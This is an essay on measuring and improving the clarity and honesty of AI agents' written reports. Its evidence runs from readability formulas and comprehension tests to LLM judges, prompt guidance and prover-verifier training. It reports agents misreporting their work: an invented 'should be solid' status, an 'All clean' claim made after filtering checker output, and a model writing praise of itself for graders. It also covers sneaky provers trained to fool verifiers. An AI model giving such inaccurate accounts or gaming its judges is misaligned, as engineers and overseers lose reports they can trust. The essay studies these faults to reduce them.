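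The available comparisons run against the idea that dense reasoning causes dense replies, though the evidence is weak because each compares different models on different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced some of the least helpful reasoning in the study by Roytburg and colleagues, yet the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate in the study of agents' replies. Kimi K2 Thinking produced the most helpful reasoning, while its relative Kimi K2.6 failed on at least 48% of its replies.

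## Measuring whether readers understand

Researchers need a good measure of clarity to establish which training method causes unclear writing. The oldest automatic measures are readability formulas like the Flesch–Kincaid grade.

### What readability formulas miss

Rudolf Flesch, who taught people to write plain English, developed the best-known formula in the early 1940s:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

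A higher score on Flesch's readability scale means easier text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch sets 60 as the minimum for plain English and reports averages of 92 for comics and 32 for the *Harvard Law Review*. He reasons that a reader has to keep every idea in a long sentence in mind until the sentence ends, and that a word like "unmistakably" has more parts to interpret than "take".

Claude Fable 5's "The disk will not lie to you", one of the metaphors collected in *why does claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, has seven words and seven syllables, so its score is

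$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 7 - 84.6 \times 1 \approx 115$$

which makes it easier than comics, although it leaves unclear how far to trust the disk. A literal version, "The information on the disk is more current than the information in the prompt", scores 66. An editor who trusted the formula would choose the metaphor. The formula also ignores word order, so "You to lie not will disk the" scores 115 too.

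*Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) explains this limitation mathematically. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the words around it, so the formula behaves like a language model that predicts each word without using the previous ones. Longer words tend to be rarer and so take more bits to predict. Ehara calculates that one school grade on the related Flesch–Kincaid scale corresponds to about 0.26 extra bits per word. Children's vocabulary grows by about 0.23 bits a year by the same measure, so a grade roughly measures how rare the words are. This part of the formula measures only rarity, and "disk" and "lie" are both common words.

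Readability formulas have some basis in evidence. Researchers fitted them to reading comprehension data from native English speakers, according to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025). Long words and difficult ideas often occur together in ordinary books, but a writer who edits for the score, as Flesch advises, can shorten the words without making the ideas easier to understand.

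*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch score had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, and the Flesch–Kincaid grade only 0.16. One summary explained that acute respiratory distress syndrome is "a very serious lung disease". People rated this summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The long name raised the difficulty scores, and the formulas don't measure whether a term is explained.

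Five language models did better in the same test, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. But the people rated how easy the summaries seemed, and a reader can find a text easy and still misunderstand it.

### Asking people what a text means

A more direct method is to ask questions that readers can answer only if they understood. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, gave 30 science and engineering students six questions on each of 30 research topics. The students answered, read an abstract, a news article or a social media thread, and answered again without looking back. Asking twice shows how much the text taught them. One of the measures is

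$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A student whose score rises from 20% to 80% has a gain of 0.75, meaning that they learned three quarters of what they didn't know before reading the text. In the experiment, median scores started below 20% and rose to about 80% after news articles and 78% after abstracts. They rose much less after threads.

Every question had an "I do not know" option, which would help to distinguish unclear sentences from misleading ones in technical reports. If the engineer read "The R2 path still trips the guard on cold runs" and was asked what fails, she would probably choose that option. If she read "The new parser replaced the old one after it corrupted twelve files" and was asked which parser corrupted the files, she might confidently choose the wrong one. The confident wrong answer is worse, because she has no reason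 to ask for help before acting on it.

The source of the answer key determines what the test measures. Soós and colleagues wrote their questions from the papers' abstracts, so a news article could score badly because it was unclear, left something out or got something wrong. An evaluation of agents' reports could use two sets of questions. One set would ask what the report claims, such as whether it says that the import lost any records. A reader who correctly answers "no" has understood the report, even if the import did lose records. The other set would ask what happened, and its answer key would come from the record of the agent's work.

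Multiple-choice options can give away an answer, so researchers sometimes ask readers for a summary instead. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people who read simple GPT-written accounts of research summarised the science more accurately than people who read the complex originals. However, language models graded the summaries, so errors in their grading could have affected the result.

Asking readers which version they prefer is easier than testing their comprehension, but less informative. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers chose the simplified summary as easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. In one pair, the original said a system used "an arbitrary threshold" to separate good translations from bad ones, and the simplified version called it "a chosen limit". Readers may well find "a chosen limit" easier, but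 it omits that the researchers had no particular reason for the number. Asking readers why the researchers chose that number would reveal that the simplified version had lost this information.

Results also depend on the reader. *Know Your Audience* (2024) divided readers into five groups by their familiarity with a topic. Simpler machine-written summaries clearly improved reported understanding in the two least familiar groups and made no detectable difference in the other three. An average over all five would understate the benefit to newcomers, so any report of a clarity score needs to include who the readers were.

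### Having several readers restate a sentence

Comprehension questions reveal an ambiguity only if the person who wrote the questions noticed it. A restatement test avoids this problem. Several readers rewrite a sentence in their own words, and a researcher sorts the versions by meaning. For the sentence about the parsers, some readers would write that the old parser damaged the files, and others that the new one did.

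A small group can easily miss the less common meaning. If a share $q$ of all readers would choose it, the probability that none of $n$ readers does is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.2$, that probability is about 33% for five readers and about 11% for ten.

Disagreement can also come from careless reading. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a sentence in which sunlight turns a woman's auburn hair to gold. In a second sentence, the hair becomes golden before the sunlight hits it. The two conflict, but because they share so many words, readers may judge that the second follows from the first. One remedy is to show readers each other's versions and ask whether the original allows both. In the parser example, most would probably agree that it does.

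Software can run a similar test. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model translated each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine into formal logic five times. Another program checked whether the five translations were equivalent and, if they weren't, produced a situation in which they gave different results. It flagged 12 requirements at first and none after a round of clarification. The model's translations of each requirement were then consistent, but engineers may interpret the requirement differently, and the translations may share a meaning that the author didn't intend.

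### What expert annotators agree on

Experts can also mark faults in a text directly. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what makes text "slop", a word for poor machine-written material. They grouped the answers into seven categories under three themes: how useful the information is, how accurate and balanced it is, and how well the text is written. Three professional copy-editors then used the categories to mark faults in news articles and short answers to search queries.

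| Theme | Category | What the editors marked | Agreement (kappa) | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Density | Too little content for the length | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness | Relevance | Material off the topic | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and balance | Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy and balance | Bias | A slanted or missing point of view | 0.15 | 0.73 |
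| Style | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Style | Coherence | Poorly organised text or sentences | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Style | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The last two columns, kappa and AC1, correct for chance agreement in different ways and can give very different scores. If two editors each flag five of 100 texts but have only one flagged text in common, they agree on 92 texts, 91 of which neither flagged. Kappa is then about 0.16 and AC1 about 0.91. Shaib and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 and call four of the categories dependable. But AC1 can be high even when editors often disagree about which texts have the fault, so factuality and bias may be less reliable than their scores suggest.

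The editors often highlighted the same passages, with 64% to 80% of highlights overlapping with the other editor's, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. Readers who object to the same sentence can evidently judge the whole text differently, which is a good reason to collect both marked passages and overall verdicts.

GPT-5's verdicts on whole texts agreed with the human verdicts barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.01). The editors agreed with one another about as poorly, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 judged worse than an editor. The passages it marked are stronger evidence that it did. When it looked for one fault at a time in the news articles, it marked something in 80% of them, close to the editors' 82%, but its highlights covered only about 3% of the text the editors had marked.

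Annotators may agree more when asked a narrower question. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked only for ambiguities that would make a summary sentence hard to check against its source, and the final labels had a kappa of about 0.73. Two other experts reviewed every case before the labels were final, which probably raised the figure. Annotators of agents' reports would need another category, because none of the seven existing categories covers a name like "R2" whose definition the reader has never seen.

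### Language models as readers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Asking the model to pretend it knows less works badly. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had models answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11. Real pupils aged 8 to 11 got 69% right, while the six models got between 96% and 98.5%. The newer and more capable of two Gemini models was less realistic. The gap narrowed when a model could take only a limited number of statements from the text before answering.

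Soós and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a model to simulate their students. By default, it was too accurate and never chose "I do not know". They had it write a short note of what a reader might remember, answer from that note alone, and give a probability for each option. Its scores were then close to the students' for news articles and abstracts, but it chose "I do not know" too often after reading threads.

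A requester who reads an agent's report is usually able enough to understand it and lacks only information. Missing information is easier to imitate than missing ability, because researchers can withhold the same information from a model, as Jiang and colleagues did with their reader model. The model may still fill the gap with a guess without detecting that it has done so.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test understanding of terms that a document defines in its own way. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model had to say whether this requirement covers a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered wrongly when it saw only the second clause, and correctly once it had the definition.

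To compare kinds of terms, Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The models made these shares of errors when they hadn't seen the definitions:

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The familiar words caused the most trouble. By analogy, "guard" in the R2 sentence could mislead readers more than "crn_hierbm25_L", which at least looks like it needs explaining.

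Asking the same question again didn't reliably expose errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash initially got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Taking the most common answer left 65% of the errors on redefined words in place. The model's stated confidence didn't help identify errors on these words either. A randomly chosen wrong answer had lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one 46% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

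Definitions from the source raised accuracy from 70% to 97%, while definitions that the model wrote from general knowledge raised it only to 71%. On questions about real contracts, the source definitions corrected 163 of 320 wrong answers but also made 83 right answers wrong. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and some of the keys were faulty. When two other models checked 20 contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. For the invented vocabularies, both agreed with the key on 18 of 20 questions, so those results are more reliable.

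These results limit what a restatement test with models can show. If a model's restatements give a sentence two different meanings, the sentence may well be ambiguous and is worth checking. If they give the same meaning ten times, the sentence could be clear, or the model could be making the same wrong assumption every time. Adding a second model helps less than it might seem, because two models can make the same mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash also answered incorrectly on 78% of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

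Wu and Xiao didn't test people, but people might make the same mistakes, since anyone who hasn't seen the exhibit could take "Trademarks" in its usual sense. Neither people nor models would report a problem, so an evaluation has to compare their answers with the meaning the writer intended. For an agent's report, the record of the agent's work can often show what that meaning was.

A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* doubts that weak models can stand in for people, and warns against training a strong model such as Fable to explain things to a weak one such as Haiku. Such training could fix the wrong faults. A small model might recognise the term "CUPED" but lose track of a long sentence, while an engineer who doesn't know the term follows the sentence easily. A writer trained on the small model's mistakes would learn to shorten the sentence and leave "CUPED" unexplained.

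Weak models can still help choose what to test. Wu and Xiao gave a small open model the answer keys and ranked contract questions by how little probability it assigned to the right answers. The top 23% of the questions contained an estimated 66% of the errors made by GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model, so some of the same questions are hard for both weak and strong models. Testing the commenter's objection would require giving people these questions and checking whether they get the same ones wrong as the models do.

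### Benchmarks from 2026

The test by Jiang and colleagues is still the most relevant to unclear reports. Other benchmarks measure features of the text without checking whether anyone understands it.

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) asked models to answer 98 scientific questions for readers at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. They counted as jargon any word missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but the share of jargon in its answers rose at all four steps for only 46% of the questions, and the amount of information did so for 33%.

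If jargon were equally likely to rise or fall at each of the four steps between reader levels, it would rise at all four about 6% of the time. The model did better than that, so it clearly had some control over its vocabulary. It had the most trouble with the last step, from postdoctoral to senior researcher, where jargon rose for 55% of the questions. Those two readers may need much the same answer, so some of these failures might not bother anyone. In a small earlier study, though, 10 of 16 people wanted the levels to be more distinct.

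NC-Bench's *Technical jargon density* ranks models on 18 writing scenarios and puts o4-mini first with 92.7%. The other top models are similarly old, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B. Counting technical words has the same weakness as counting syllables, because it wouldn't flag "the guard" as jargon. Neither Panigrahi and August nor Jiang and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so we can't tell from their figures whether the newest models write more clearly.

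### A public test of articulacy

*Superhuman Articulacy* proposes that an independent body create a public test of how well models communicate. If OpenAI published such a test, critics could object that OpenAI already used the same grading principles in training. A public ranking would give developers a reason to compete, and companies that sell training data could use the test as a template. The essay suggests starting with existing tests of technical summarisation with detailed rubrics, perhaps based on principles drawn up by skilled writers.

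The main objection in the comments is that welcome falsehoods would pass a clarity rubric as easily as unwelcome truths. If graders also find good news easier to accept, the falsehoods will score higher. A second weakness is that even an unbiased LLM judge using the rubric could give a high score to a report that people can't follow.

The objection holds for a test with a single score, but clarity is still worth measuring. *Superhuman Articulacy* argues that if models wrote clearly, a misleading report would be more likely to reflect dishonesty than clumsy wording. The test therefore needs to include tasks with disappointing results and to score separately whether readers understand the report and whether it is true.

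In the earlier case, the engineer's import handles forty small files correctly but loses records from six of ten large ones. Readers can show whether they arrive at a single meaning, but we can fill in the other two columns only by checking the record of the import.

| Report | Readers recover the intended meaning | The record supports it | It includes the main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "R2 drops rows on 6/10 of the L set." | No | Yes | Yes |
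| "The import can no longer lose records." | Yes | No | No |
| "All forty small files loaded without losing a record." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The import lost records from six of the ten large files." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Calibration needs a fourth score, calculated over many reports, because a single outcome can't show whether "probably" was the right word. Reading time is also worth recording, because a report can do well on every score and still be three times too long.

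Adding the columns together would hide what is wrong with each report. The first and third both score two out of three, but the first needs only rewording, while the third needs to include the fact that the import failed on six files.

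## Reducing unclear and misleading writing

### Telling the model how to write

The quickest remedy is to change the model's instructions. Anthropic gives developers using Claude Fable 5 a passage to add to their instructions. Under this guidance, the model can use shorthand between tool calls but should write its final message for a reader who hasn't seen the work. It should begin that message with one sentence on what happened or what it found, then give the details in complete sentences. It should leave out arrow chains, long hyphenated compounds and labels it made up earlier, and explain every file name or setting in plain language. It should choose clarity over brevity when it can't achieve both.

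Another passage tells the model to keep reports short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, not by squeezing everything into fragments. If only two of a dozen checks affect the engineer's next step, the model should explain those two properly and drop the other ten.

To reduce overclaiming, Anthropic has the model check each claim against a tool result from the same session before reporting progress. The model should mention failed tests and skipped steps, and label anything it hasn't verified. Anthropic also advises developers to tell the model who the work is for and what that person needs. The engineer could write that her manager will read the report and has to decide by five o'clock whether the new import can run tonight.

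For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adds an instruction against mannered prose such as "a dial worth turning". Developers can paste in a paragraph that defines mannered prose and gives examples, or write "Please remove all mannered prose." They can also ask for a closing recap that makes sense to someone who reads only the last message. If their product hides the output of the model's commands, they should tell the model, because otherwise it may run a command to show users something they won't see.

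OpenAI and Google gave some similar advice for their 2025 models. In its published instructions for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI told the model to pass on the important lines of command output because users don't see it. OpenAI also gave developers a separate setting for the length of answers. Google wrote in its guide to Gemini 3 that the model gives short, direct answers by default, so developers who wanted more explanation had to ask for it. Both companies have since released newer models, which may need different instructions.

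Few of these instructions have published evidence behind them:

| Instruction | Fault it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check each progress claim against a tool result | Overclaiming | Anthropic reports that it nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but gives no figures |
| Outcome first, full sentences, no made-up labels | Unclear references | Anthropic says it helps, without figures; similar requirements in Jiang and colleagues' experiment cut failures by about ten percentage points |
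| Replace mannered prose with literal statements | Metaphors | Anthropic says it helps, without figures |
| End with a recap that stands on its own | Missing context | Recommendation only |

Even careful checking of individual claims has limits. "All forty small files loaded without losing a record" would pass because a tool result supports it, but the report is misleading if it leaves out the large files. A tool result can also be too weak to support the claim. The agent that reported "All clean" had a result to cite, but only after filtering out most of the style checker's output.

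Anthropic has stricter wording for agents that handle payments or figures other people rely on. The agent may say a check was done only if a tool result confirmed it before the agent acted. Otherwise, it must say who told it. If the engineer had mentioned that last night's backup worked, the agent would have to write "You told me the backup worked", so she would know the agent had not checked.

### When instructions stop working

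Some users say that style instructions stop working after a while. One found that a request for brevity worked for about two turns before Claude went back to long replies, and that putting style rules in memory or in a project's instruction file didn't help for long either. The user then wrote a script to detect long replies and request shorter ones, but abandoned it because the extra requests used too much of their usage allowance. Another user says that asking for a concise answer in the prompt itself helps immensely.

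These are a few people's impressions, and the model matters too. When a third user gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 the same task and style instructions, Opus 5 wrote a page and a half, while Opus 4.6 wrote 100 to 150 readable words.

If instructions lose influence as more text follows them, repeating them close to the reply should help. Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.1 is consistent with this. Anthropic prefers putting the warning about mannered prose in a user message rather than in the general instructions, and it recommends resending the reminder about hidden output each time the model receives such output. But it doesn't publish a comparison of earlier and later placement for either instruction.

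An instruction can also become outdated when a newer model no longer has the fault it was written to correct. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the formatting rules for two versions of Claude's consumer app. The rules for Fable 5 banned bullets and numbered lists from reports and technical documentation unless the user asked for them. The rules for Fable 5.1 allow lists whenever the content has enough parts for them to help. Anthropic explains that earlier models overused bullets and bold type, while Fable 5.1 tends to underuse them. If a developer kept the old ban, Fable 5.1 might put twelve test results in one paragraph, where they would be hard to pick out. In the guide to Fable 5.2, Anthropic includes a section on instructions written for earlier models.

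The consumer app's rules also show how brevity can conflict with clarity. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Anthropic had added instructions to the Fable 5.1 version to keep answers brief and focused, keep caveats short, and explain things at a high level unless the user asks for depth. These instructions suit casual questions, but in a technical report the caveat "I haven't tried large files" may be the most important sentence, and a high-level summary may leave out the definition of a term. Anthropic doesn't publish the corresponding instructions for Claude Code, its coding agent, so outsiders can't see how it balances brevity and clarity there.

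### Rewriting one report

Suppose the engineer asked an agent to make the nightly import faster, and it sent her this report:

> R2 in → guard trips cold, so gated on warm cache. L-set drops look like the dedupe edge. Suite green, should be solid for tonight.

To rewrite it, somebody first has to find out what each phrase refers to. The agent's record supplies the answers:

| Phrase | What the record shows |
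|---|---|
| "R2 in" | The agent has replaced the nightly import with a version that reads files in parallel |
| "guard trips cold" | The new version runs out of memory when the cache is empty |
| "gated on warm cache" | If the cache is empty, the old version runs instead |
| "L-set drops" | The new version lost records from six of the ten large test files |
| "look like the dedupe edge" | The agent suspects the step that removes duplicates but hasn't tested it |
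| "Suite green" | All forty small test files loaded without losing a record |
| "should be solid for tonight" | No result supports this, and the lost records contradict it |

Once the shorthand has been replaced with sentences, the next step is to check the claims. "The tests pass, so the import should be safe to run tonight" is clear, but it repeats the false reassurance. The last claim should be removed, "Suite green" needs the number and size of the files, and the suspected cause needs a warning that the agent hasn't tested it.

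The engineer most needs to know whether she can use the new import, so that goes first. The agent has already set it to run, which means that she also has a decision to make before tonight. The original never mentions one. The finished report could read:

> The faster import isn't ready, because it lost records from six of the ten large files I tested. It loaded all forty small files without losing a record. The step that removes duplicates may be the cause, but I haven't checked. The new version will run tonight if the cache is full. If the cache is empty, the old version will run, because the new one runs out of memory. Should I switch back to the old version until I fix the problem?

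This version has 83 words and the original had 24, but much of the extra length is optional. If the engineer only has to make the decision, the agent could write, "The faster import lost records from six of the ten large files I tested, and it may run tonight. Should I switch back to the old version?" That message uses full sentences but takes only 27 words, about as many as the shorthand, because it leaves out details the engineer doesn't need.

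### Editing after the fact

An editor with only the original report couldn't have written either version, because "L-set drops" might have meant lost records, slower loading or network failures, and the report doesn't include the numbers six or ten. An editor who guessed "The large files load more slowly" would have made the warning clear but wrong.

Rewriting a sentence in a plainer style can also change its meaning. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, applies Anthropic's rule on mannered prose to a message about a budgeting app. It changes the claim that automatic imports "give your budget a clearer runway" to "Automatic imports can save you time." The new sentence is much easier to understand, but in finance a runway is how long the money will last, so the writer may have meant that users could see further ahead. Finding out would require asking the writer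 or checking a record of what the feature does.

Researchers noticed this risk early in work on *text simplification*, the automatic rewriting of difficult text in easier language. In 2022, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues published *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, which sorts errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions. In the import report, an insertion might add that the agent had fixed the lost records. A deletion might turn "All forty small files loaded" into "All files loaded". A substitution might replace "may be the cause" with "is the cause". Devaraj and colleagues found such errors in both the output of simplification models and the standard datasets used as good examples. Existing automatic scores often missed them. Today's models are far more capable, but each of these edits still makes a sentence simpler.

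This is why Jiang and colleagues gave their rewriting model the record of the agent's work. For important texts, Anthropic suggests having the model write a draft, review it against set criteria and revise it, each in a separate request. For Fable 5, it recommends leaving the checking to helper agents that start with a new context, because they tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. A new helper may also notice an unexplained label, provided it reads the report before opening the files.

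Some systems separate research from writing. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to search the web and save notes, with each statement linked to a stored source. A second agent, which can't search, writes the report from these notes, one section per session, and checks each section against a list of requirements before moving on. The researchers chose this arrangement because reports written in one go tended to read like lists of facts without explanation.

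On a test of 100 research tasks, the arrangement improved analysis more than readability. An LLM judge gave these scores to two systems that both used GPT-5:

| System | Insight | Readability | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's open research agent | 50.76 | 49.72 | 34.74% |
| FS-Researcher | 54.44 | 51.26 | 60.04% |

Insight rose by 3.68 points and readability by 1.54. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gains came from the separate writing stage. Nobody tested whether people understood the reports.

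The same experiment shows again that readable reports can have weak support. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, FS-Researcher's readability score was almost the same, at 51.54, but its citation accuracy was 76.17%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5's tendency to stack several citations at the end of a paragraph, which makes it hard to match a source to a claim. Readers who judged the two versions by their prose would have had little reason to check one more carefully than the other.

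Technical writers have a much older approach, the *controlled language*, which restricts vocabulary and grammar. Aerospace companies write maintenance manuals in one called ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English. It gives each approved word a single meaning where possible, limits sentence length and doesn't allow more than three nouns in a row. In 1995, Shubert, Spyridakis and colleagues found that an earlier version of the language made a complex procedure easier to understand.

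In agents' reports, such rules would catch a long chain of nouns or a word used in two senses. They would be less likely to catch "R2", because the standard lets companies add their own technical names, and a program can't check whether a particular reader knows them. "The disk will not lie to you" would also pass any limit on sentence length.

### Training a model to be checked

Instructions have to be added to every product, and they work against any habits the model learned in training. Changing the training reward could remove those habits. The best-known experiment with this approach is reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), which uses *legible* to mean clear and easy to check.

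The method trains three roles on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the *verifier*, reads a solution and predicts whether it is correct. A much larger *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a *sneaky prover* tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. If $v(x,y)$ is the verifier's score for solution $y$ to problem $x$, a simplified version of the two rewards is

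$$R_{\text{helpful}} = \begin{cases} v(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{sneaky}} = \begin{cases} v(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In each round of training, the verifier learns from the provers' solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the provers then train against the improved verifier. Suppose a sneaky prover hides a wrong subtraction by skipping two steps. Once the verifier has seen enough of these solutions, it gives lower scores to solutions that skip steps. The helpful prover can then score higher by writing the steps out, even where its own subtraction was right.

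A fixed judge wouldn't create this pressure for long, because a writer could learn which phrases it rates highly. The sneaky prover keeps finding such weaknesses, and the judge's next round of training fixes them.

The researchers then had people check solutions under a time limit. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. This supports the suspicion that rewarding only correctness can make writing less clear, at least for short mathematical solutions.

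The helpful prover, which was trained to be legible as well as correct, improved at mathematics only about half as much as the model trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues proposed having one model find the answer and another explain it, which could avoid some of this loss.

The study also doesn't show whether this training would work for agents' reports, which may depend on files the reader hasn't read. The people checking the mathematics could see the whole problem. The study's models are also long out of date. To train an agent's reports this way, a developer would need to establish which reports were true, and few reports come with correct answers to check against. The developer could check some claims against the record of the agent's work, such as which tests ran and what they returned.

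### Rubrics that reward clear writing

Developers can also reward clarity directly by including it in an LLM judge's criteria. Moonshot described such a scheme in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. For requests without checkable answers, the model wrote several responses, and a copy of the model, used as a critic, compared them in pairs. The critic applied general criteria, rules against particular tricks, and criteria people had written for specific kinds of request.

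One general criterion, clarity and relevance, favoured responses that met the user's need without unnecessary detail, avoided long lists and gave a single definite answer when the user asked for a choice. The rules against tricks penalised praise for the user and any statement about how good the response was. A rule like that could have discouraged the declarations of good conduct that Anthropic saw Claude Mythos 5 write for its graders.

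Moonshot acknowledged that its scheme could, as a side effect, reward confidence where caution was appropriate, because the rules penalised disclaimers and hedging and the clarity criterion favoured decisive answers. Under such a rubric, "The import is ready" might score higher than "The import handled the small files, but I haven't tried large ones." Both are clear, but the second would be marked down only for including a doubt that the engineer needs to know about.

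A better rubric would distinguish empty caveats from informative ones. An engineer who reads "I haven't tried large files" knows which test is missing, whereas "This may not be accurate" could follow any sentence and doesn't help the engineer decide where to look. The judge could check whether a caveat would change what the reader does next. Anthropic has its model apply the same criterion to details.

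Moonshot also kept training the critic on problems with checkable answers, to tie its judgements to an external standard. But the company didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the clarity criterion, so the criterion's effect on readers is unknown. The later Kimi K2.6 did no better than average in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but Moonshot may have changed the rubric by then.

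### Judges that know only what the reader knows

If judges excuse unexplained labels because they can look them up in the record, an obvious fix is to withhold it. The judge would receive only the engineer's request and files and the report, and would have to explain what each claim means.

This judge couldn't detect false claims, so a developer would need a second judge that has access to the record and scores accuracy. Averaging the two scores would still give half the available reward to a false report that scores 1 for clarity and 0 for accuracy. Multiplying them would give no reward to that report or to a true one that nobody can understand.

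A judge without the record can still guess what a sentence means. It might take "the guard" in the R2 sentence for a security check and pass the sentence as clear. To catch this mistake, the first judge could restate the report in its own words, and the second judge could compare the restatement with the record. If the first judge writes that a security check rejected the import, but the record shows that the import ran out of memory, the report has misled its reader. The comparison would also catch false claims, because an accurate restatement of a false claim conflicts with the record too. To catch omissions, the second judge could add questions about the main results, such as whether any large file lost records.

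Another possibility is to show the judge only a fragment of the report. A paragraph that mentions "R2" five pages after defining it would then lose marks, as it should if readers have probably forgotten or skipped the definition. But the judge would also penalise an ordinary "it" that refers to the previous paragraph. A writer trained this way might define every term in every paragraph. Showing the judge everything up to a certain point would be closer to how people read. The judge would then penalise only terms that the writer uses before explaining them.

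Jiang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since they got a usable reply much more often when a reader model chose among several than when they took the first. But choosing a reply doesn't change the model, whereas during training the model can learn, over thousands of attempts, what a particular judge misses. A proper experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a judge that sees the full record and one with the pair of judges. People who hadn't seen the work would then read both copies' reports, restate them and answer questions about the results. If the reader model rated the second copy's reports clearer but people understood them no better, that copy would have learned only to satisfy the reader model.

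### What clearer reports can cost

A report that defines everything can be so long that the reader misses the result. The 27-word version of the import report avoids this by leaving out details, which works only if the agent knows what its reader has to decide. An engineer who planned to repair the new version tonight would need the details about memory and duplicates, but her manager wouldn't.

Plain descriptions can also be too imprecise for experts. "The tool that removes duplicates" is easy to understand, but an engineer can't search her code for it. If the function is called `merge_rows`, the best report uses that name and explains it once, as in "`merge_rows`, the function that removes duplicates". Anthropic instructs the model to do this by giving each identifier its own plain-language clause. A reward based only on readers who don't know the code might teach the model to drop the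 name.

The most serious drawback is that false reports can become more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues found in their experiment that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training progressed. The developer would release only the helpful prover, but a helpful model also makes mistakes, and it has learned to present its solutions in a form that readers accept. The engineer reading "All files loaded correctly" in the import report would have no reason to ask a question, though "L-set drops" might have prompted one.

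Training for clarity therefore needs accuracy rewards alongside it, such as penalties for wrong guesses, and reward models that don't favour confident padding.
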